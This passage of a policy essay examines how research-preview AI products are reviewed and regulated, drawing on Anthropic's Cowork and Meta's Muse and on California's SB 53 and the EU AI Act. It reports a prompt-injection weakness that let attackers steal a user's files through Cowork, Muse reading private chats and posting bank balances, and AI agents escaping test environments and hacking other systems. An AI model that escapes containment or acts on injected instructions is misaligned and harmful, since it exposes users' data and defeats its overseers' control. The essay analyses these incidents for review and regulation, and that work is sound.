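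The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in October 2025, before Cowork's release, in a feature that let Claude run code. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem without fixing it. A review triggered only by a new model would have had no reason to re-examine it. Reviewers of the product should have asked which known faults became worse once Claude could read a folder on a user's computer.

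This is good evidence that fast, separate development weakens review. Anthropic built Cowork's first version in ten days, and a small team in a hurry may not know what a colleague elsewhere learned three months before. It isn't known whether Cowork's makers had heard of Rehberger's report, and they may have known about it and accepted the risk. Some companies also deliberately exempt their experimental teams from ordinary checks. Seismic relaxed its rules for its incubation team, and Amp's engineers stopped requiring code review.

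The same episode also supports the opposite view, that releasing a product early to a small group limits the harm from a fault. Outsiders found the attack within two days, when only Max subscribers with a Mac could use Cowork, and PromptArmor reported no real thefts. If Anthropic had spent six more months on private testing, it might have found the fault itself, or it might have released the same fault to every paying customer at once. An attack that works 11.2% of the time and reaches every user once would succeed against about 112 people in a preview of 1,000 and more than a million in a product with 10 million users.

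Small previews expose common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000 each month. In a preview with 1,000 users, there is about a 10% chance that anyone will encounter it in the first month. In a product with 10 million users, it will affect about 1,000 people a month. Criminals also have little reason to attack a product that hardly anyone uses, so a preview without attacks does not prove that the product is secure.

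Muse grew too fast to benefit much from a small release. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) described the agent as secure and private. In November, *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on internal posts in which Meta staff said the agent had read Signal chats and posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. They may have been, but in a product with so many accounts, even a rare fault affects many people.

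A change in what the product can access or do would be a better trigger for review. An experiment that only rearranges a chat window could launch the same day. One that can read new kinds of private data, contact other systems or act without asking would need a new security test, whichever model it uses. A small audience would justify a shorter review, but the product would still need one.

### What the law requires of a preview

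California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

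SB 53 has no exception for products labeled as research previews. The developer has to publish the report if the preview gives the public a new frontier model, but a new app on a model that is already out, such as Cowork, does not require a new report. The faults in Cowork also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

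SB 53 focuses on releases but also regulates internal use. Large developers must review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, usually every three months. The law therefore also covers a product lab that tries an unreleased model on its colleagues, although the duty applies to the model and not the lab's prototype.

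Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for AI developers also apply when they place a model on the market. This includes supplying it free in the course of business, so a research preview for European customers counts. Providers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, companies should update their report on a model if the way it is used or built into other systems changes materially, which could cover an agent like Cowork. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

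The Act is harder to apply to internal use. Under its introductory text, a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a product, but there is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An agent that summarises meetings for a few employees would probably qualify for the exception. It is less clear whether an unreleased model would qualify if it writes much of the code for a product that millions of people use.

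The dispute over the research exemption began when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says that the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

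The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, which favours the companies if the agents ran on unreleased models. But it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a real company was hacked. The companies could answer that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, whereas these agents were supposed to stay inside one. That defence would be weaker for an agent running on a model that customers could already buy.
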